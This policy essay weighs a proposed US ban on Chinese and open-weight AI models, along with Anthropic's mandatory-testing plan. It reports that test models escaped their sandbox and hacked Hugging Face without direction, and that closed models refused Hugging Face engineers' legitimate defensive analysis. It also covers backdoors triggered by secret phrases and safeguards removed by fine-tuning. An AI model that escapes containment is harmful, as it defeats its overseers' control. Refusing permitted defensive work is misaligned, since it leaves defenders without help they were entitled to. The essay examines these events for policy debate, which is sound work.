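Hawley's office called DeepSeek "data-harvesting", a charge that fits the company's online service. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company, whose privacy policy provides for storing them in China. But DeepSeek receives nothing from people who run the weights on their own computers or on an American host's. Banning the app would meet the privacy objection without restricting the weights.

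A model run locally keeps whatever its developer trained into it. The software developer Simon Willison notes that when the training data is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model will add backdoors to the code it writes. He adds that Alibaba's Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about Taiwan. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike, which later signed Nvidia's letter, found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time, and about 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned a customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this.

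Wolfe does not address hidden flaws. Nvidia's letter responds to that concern by arguing that outsiders can examine and repair an open model. CrowdStrike could run its test because the weights were public, and Perplexity, another signatory, retrained R1 to answer questions that China censors. This is a good answer to censorship, which anyone can find by questioning the model, but a weaker one to a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because testers may never try that phrase. The backdoor risk would justify keeping Chinese models away from weapons and power grids, but it hardly matters for everyday uses such as sorting recipes.

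Dependence on a rival is a longer-term worry. Sharma, also in Lawfare, compares China's free models with Huawei's telecom business. Sharma writes that the developer gives the weights away, sells the services around them, and ends up with customers who depend on it. The venture capital firm Sequoia accepts that users control the versions they download, but argues that businesses come to rely on the next release. Beijing could stop the releases. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing is undecided, since President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability".

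Wolfe's answer is to compete, which would give users alternatives to Chinese models. A ban would immediately cut off the access that hawks fear Beijing may cut off later. Hawks can reply that switching gets harder as more products rely on Chinese models, but users of open weights can at least keep running the old model while they look for a replacement.

The hawks also accuse Chinese companies of copying through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to gain some of its abilities without paying for the research. Fedasiuk (2026) calls this practice freeriding in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025. White House officials said Moonshot had taken K3's capabilities from Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026).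 Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that one official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed.

The signatories of Nvidia's letter replied that distillation is a common and mostly legitimate technique, and that narrower laws should deal with unlawful copying. Closing American weights would not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers, but better defenses might. Zhou reports that Anthropic reduced by 90 to 99 percent the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from its models, though it lost some revenue and disrupted legitimate users. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, suggested that such defenses reduced the need for the government to step in.

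Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, raised a different economic objection. He said that open models would lead to "full AI communism", and defended this by citing the enormous capital that frontier AI requires. If anyone can have a nearly equal model for the cost of running it, investors may not pay to train the next one. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* replied that the internet also needed vast investment in cables, routers and data centers, and that open software flourished on top of it.

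The comparison is imperfect because the owner of a cable can charge everyone who uses it, while the developer of an open model cannot charge people who run a copy. The internet's history is therefore more encouraging for companies that rent out computers than for those that train models. Ball's prediction had not come true by November, when Anthropic began selling shares to the public, four months after K3. Reason's readers would in any case hesitate to ban a cheap product to protect the investors in an expensive one, and Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting such a ban.

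American open models can also help China. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a 13-billion-weight version of Llama to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's license prohibited military use but did not stop them. Meta called the use of a single outdated model irrelevant given China's own spending on AI.

Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reply has become stronger. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and China's army has little reason to prefer an American one. The objection would become stronger again if American companies published weights that China could not match. The remedy would then be to restrict American releases, but Gupta and Reddie warn that such limits most hurt startups and academic researchers, who can't afford to screen who downloads their work.

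### Petti's facts and his coalition

Petti says open-weight models account for around 80 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a figure from a benchmarking website called Smophy. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the share at about a third in late 2025. It could have risen that fast, since cheap and capable open models kept arriving, but one secondary source is weak evidence. Share of traffic can also differ from share of spending, because customers tend to send bulk work to cheap models. Petti describes OpenRouter as automatically matching users to the best model, but that feature is optional, and developers usually choose for themselves.

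He is wrong that "all the commercial Chinese models" are open-weight. In 2025 Alibaba sold its strongest model, Qwen3-Max, only through an online service, and ByteDance kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. He also overstates the contrast with the American companies. OpenAI has open-weight models too, as Scientific American notes, although it keeps its best ones closed.

The coalition is partly real. Rhodium Group places Anthropic alongside the hawks in favor of tighter controls on chips and computing, but the evidence for a shared push to ban open weights is weaker. A source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every few months, but Anthropic's chief executive denied seeking one. The Commerce rule, Petti's example from November, restricts where Chinese companies can train models but doesn't stop Americans from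 running them.

Petti also counted Huang's resignation from Nvidia that month as a loss for open weights, writing in Reason, "that piece is off the chessboard." Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, four days after the article appeared.

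## Mandatory safety testing and the charge that the AI safety movement reduces safety

Petti includes AI safety activists in the coalition he sees opposing open weights, and Anthropic is the large AI company closest to their cause. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter within days, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Anthropic was then the only one of the three leading closed developers that had not signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models*.

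### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it was misaligned, meaning that it tended to pursue goals its developer did not intend. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective.

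Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had given more detail in June. It compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration regulates, and proposed that a government agency or an authorized private organization test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic had until then mostly supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, but Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

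Amodei's demands grew in the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how far AI systems could build their own successors. The June plan let the government block deployment, and the November plan would extend that power to "internal frontier training/deployments", so officials could stop work on an unreleased model.

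### Safeguards that come off

Suppose a model contains enough information to help someone make a dangerous virus. Its developer trains it to refuse requests for such help, screens conversations with a second program, and closes the accounts of users who keep trying. Testers who use the model through the developer's service may get nothing harmful out of it, so they pass it. Then the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the refusals away and use the model without screening or an account. The model contains the same information as before, but it would now fail the test.

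A useful test of open weights therefore has to start with the safeguards removed. The testers would fine-tune the model to be as harmful as a skilled attacker could make it and then measure what it can do. They would also have to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet, because attackers will still have the weights years later. A cautious regulator would refuse approval more often, because nobody can recall the weights after a mistaken approval.

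A rule that treats open and closed models alike on paper would therefore stop more open ones in practice. In his headline, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. That goes too far, since a model without dangerous capabilities would pass, but it is close to true for the most capable open models. Amodei answered that testing should show whether openness adds risk and whether developers can reduce that risk, and cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on new ways of training open models.

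A developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has little to uncover. This is more promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialized, than for cybersecurity, where finding flaws to fix takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit.

### Reason on the safety movement

Reason attacked government powers of this kind in 2024, in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The article covers California's SB 1047 and a harsher federal draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, written by an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. The draft would have created an agency and required companies to get its permission before developing a wide range of AI systems. The agency's administrator could halt research on a model that proved too capable and shut down the whole frontier industry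 for six months. If the president declared an emergency, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. Buying or selling a single high-performance chip without the right form would have been a crime.

The draft also required open-source projects to verify and track every user and to ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". That requirement alone would have ended open release, because a developer cannot check the identity of someone who gets a copy from a friend. Reason's alarm about the draft was justified, although the writer admitted that no member of Congress had sponsored it. Amodei's proposals contain no user registry, but they include the draft's central power, which lets officials stop a model they judge too dangerous.

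Matthew Petti broadened the criticism in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in Reason on September 22, 2026. He argued that would-be regulators, some of them leaders of AI companies, were pushing to keep the technology "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly". He wrote that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of an understanding of AI and of the technology needed to defend against its harmful uses. He blamed this push on a nearly religious belief that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity.

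### Defenders and open models

An incident that July illustrated Petti's point about defense. OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days.

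Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They then used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks told his followers that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security."

Closed developers have a reason for these refusals. In recent breaches, according to the reporters Soni and Singh, attackers got help from models by passing off their requests as legitimate defense work. A developer could instead verify security teams in advance and give them a less restricted model. That would help large companies, but probably not a small one that hasn't applied before it discovers a break-in. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's cofounder, wanted stronger models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones".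 His business depends on open models, which gives him a reason to favor them, but the refusals did happen.

The incident shows that an open model can help a defender when closed ones refuse, but not that every stronger model should be open too. Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The closed models that attacked Hugging Face were more capable than any open-weight model, and people worried about AI safety in effect told Perrigo's readers to imagine the same abilities in a model anyone can download.

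### The months before open models catch up

The further open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, the longer attackers must wait to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

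Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the top models on October 23. If the gap holds, an open-weight model would match its hacking skills by about May 2027. It could happen sooner, because Barry's comparison came before the early November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts three months behind on general benchmarks.

Until then, defenders can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable unmonitored model. AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* mentions "adaptation buffers", periods in which society prepares for a capability that will eventually spread. The idea fits Reason's position better than a permanent restriction because it assumes that the capability will spread. But a buffer only helps defenders who can use the closed models. If the models refuse their requests, as they refused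 Hugging Face's, defenders lose much of the head start.

For some attacks, defenders have far less than six months. Firefox's developers publish a repair in the browser's public code before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can use the delay to study the repair, work out the flaw and exploit it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks this way on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at more than 200 million. GLM-5.3 is already public, so withholding the next open model would not remove this danger, and software makers will have to ship their repairs faster.

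Even some supporters of open models had doubts by then. After a run of serious vulnerabilities in October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, asked whether he had underestimated their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", but expected discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before leveling off.

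Closed models' safeguards also fail. The signatories of Nvidia's letter wrote that relying on closed models alone "is not inherently safe" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic's September report on misuse of its own models supports this. According to the summary in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), people had repeatedly got around the safeguards for purposes including cyberattacks, mass surveillance, and the development of conventional and biological weapons.

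This narrows the difference between open and closed models, because a determined attacker may get help from either, but some difference remains. Anthropic could write the report because it can see how people use its models. If the same people had used downloaded weights, Anthropic would not have seen their activity and could not have cut off their access.

### Biological weapons

Amodei expects biology to favor attackers much more than cybersecurity does. In Anthropic's July statement, he worried that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defense would take years even in the best case, he said, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccine development. Vaccinating a population takes much longer than sending a software fix to millions of computers, which a company can do in a day.

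The evidence for this danger is thinner than for cyberattacks. Amodei himself wrote in June only that biological risks "may soon follow". Millar's summary of the September report groups biological weapons with several other kinds of misuse and does not separate attempts from successes, so it doesn't show that anyone came close to making one. Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools, for work such as reading the literature and writing code. The models could therefore plausibly help a malicious biologist, but the finding is little evidence of whether they would help an amateur, who would also need laboratory skills.

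Reason's 2024 article does not discuss biological weapons. Petti's argument that the public needs AI to defend itself also applies poorly to them, because a hospital with the best open model would still have to wait for a vaccine. If an open-weight model could help a bioterrorist succeed who would otherwise fail, the case for blocking its release would be strong, and testing it before release is the obvious way to find out whether it could.

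### Who would hold the power

Others share Petti's fear of concentration. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but says restrictions may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

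Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another and with Chinese developers, so "monopoly" is too strong a word. Someone writing on Anthropic's behalf, in a post archived by The Code, also replied that the company wants stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which would help challengers, including those with open weights.

That reply works for harmless models but is weaker for dangerous ones. A model that can help take over a company's network is no less dangerous because closed models could do the same six months earlier. If regulators test for dangerous capabilities, an open model that gains them will fail, even if closed models have since advanced further. If regulators relax the test for models behind the frontier, they will allow the kind of release that Amodei fears.

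Chinese models pose another problem for Amodei's plan. If a Chinese developer publishes an untested model, the American government can either let people download it, in which case the rule binds only American developers, or stop them, which would amount to the ban he says he doesn't want. His answer is to bring China into the testing system. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since it would suffer from them too.

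Tosin Akintola was more worried about the government. On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Akintola wrote in Reason that Amodei "has a short memory". The Trump administration had already blocked the deployment of frontier models, including Anthropic's, after Anthropic objected to how the administration used the company's technology. Amodei now wanted to give officials more power over releases, without defining the "unacceptable risk" that would let them use that power.

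This is a serious objection. An administration that dislikes a company could call its next model unacceptable, and an open-weight developer with few lawyers would be an easier target than Anthropic. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, and in June he asked for protections against political favoritism. A good statute might restrain officials more than they are restrained now, since the administration blocked Anthropic's models without one. But Akintola has reason to doubt that officials who abused their existing powers would respect the limits on new ones.

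Akintola also accused Anthropic of ignoring its own advice about outside evaluators. On November 5 the nonprofit METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and noted that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". That supports Petti's complaint that the public doesn't understand the state of AI. Publishing weights would not have solved this problem, because much of the evidence about a company's research speed is in its internal records. A law giving evaluators the right to publish would help more, and Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators could include that right.

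### Ideology and money

Petti opens his September article by asking whether it isn't "weird" that the most dramatic warnings about AI come from inside AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just publicly agreed that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Petti attributes such warnings to ideology, arguing that AI companies and their gloomiest critics share a cluster of beliefs about the future that includes effective altruism. He calls this cluster "TESCREAL", a label from the philosopher Émile Torres.

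Other critics suspect a commercial motive, and one is easy to see. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open competitors, mainly Chinese, then copied and turned into cheap commodities.

Scott Alexander answered the commercial charge in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology and before Anthropic existed. Several employees have also quit AI companies to give warnings, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares.

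That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't answer Petti's charge, because someone who has worried about superintelligence since 2013 could be the kind of believer he describes. The survey is a better answer, because it is hard to attribute the views of hundreds of academics to one small movement. Sincere people also don't necessarily deserve power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the head of the company that is winning the race help set its pace.

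Critics of the AI safety movement have also drawn suspicion. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted many of the attacks on people who warn about AI.

A motive is a reason to check a claim. When a drug company says that a rival's pill damages the liver, regulators should remember that the company wants the rival's customers, and then test the pill. Anthropic's account of how people misuse its models deserves similar caution because outsiders cannot see the conversations. Epoch AI's Firefox test deserves less because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ran it. Petti questions whether AI will improve itself explosively or pursue destructive goals of its own, but the test's result doesn't depend on either belief. A criminal with $1,000 and a downloaded model could break into a browser even if both are wrong.
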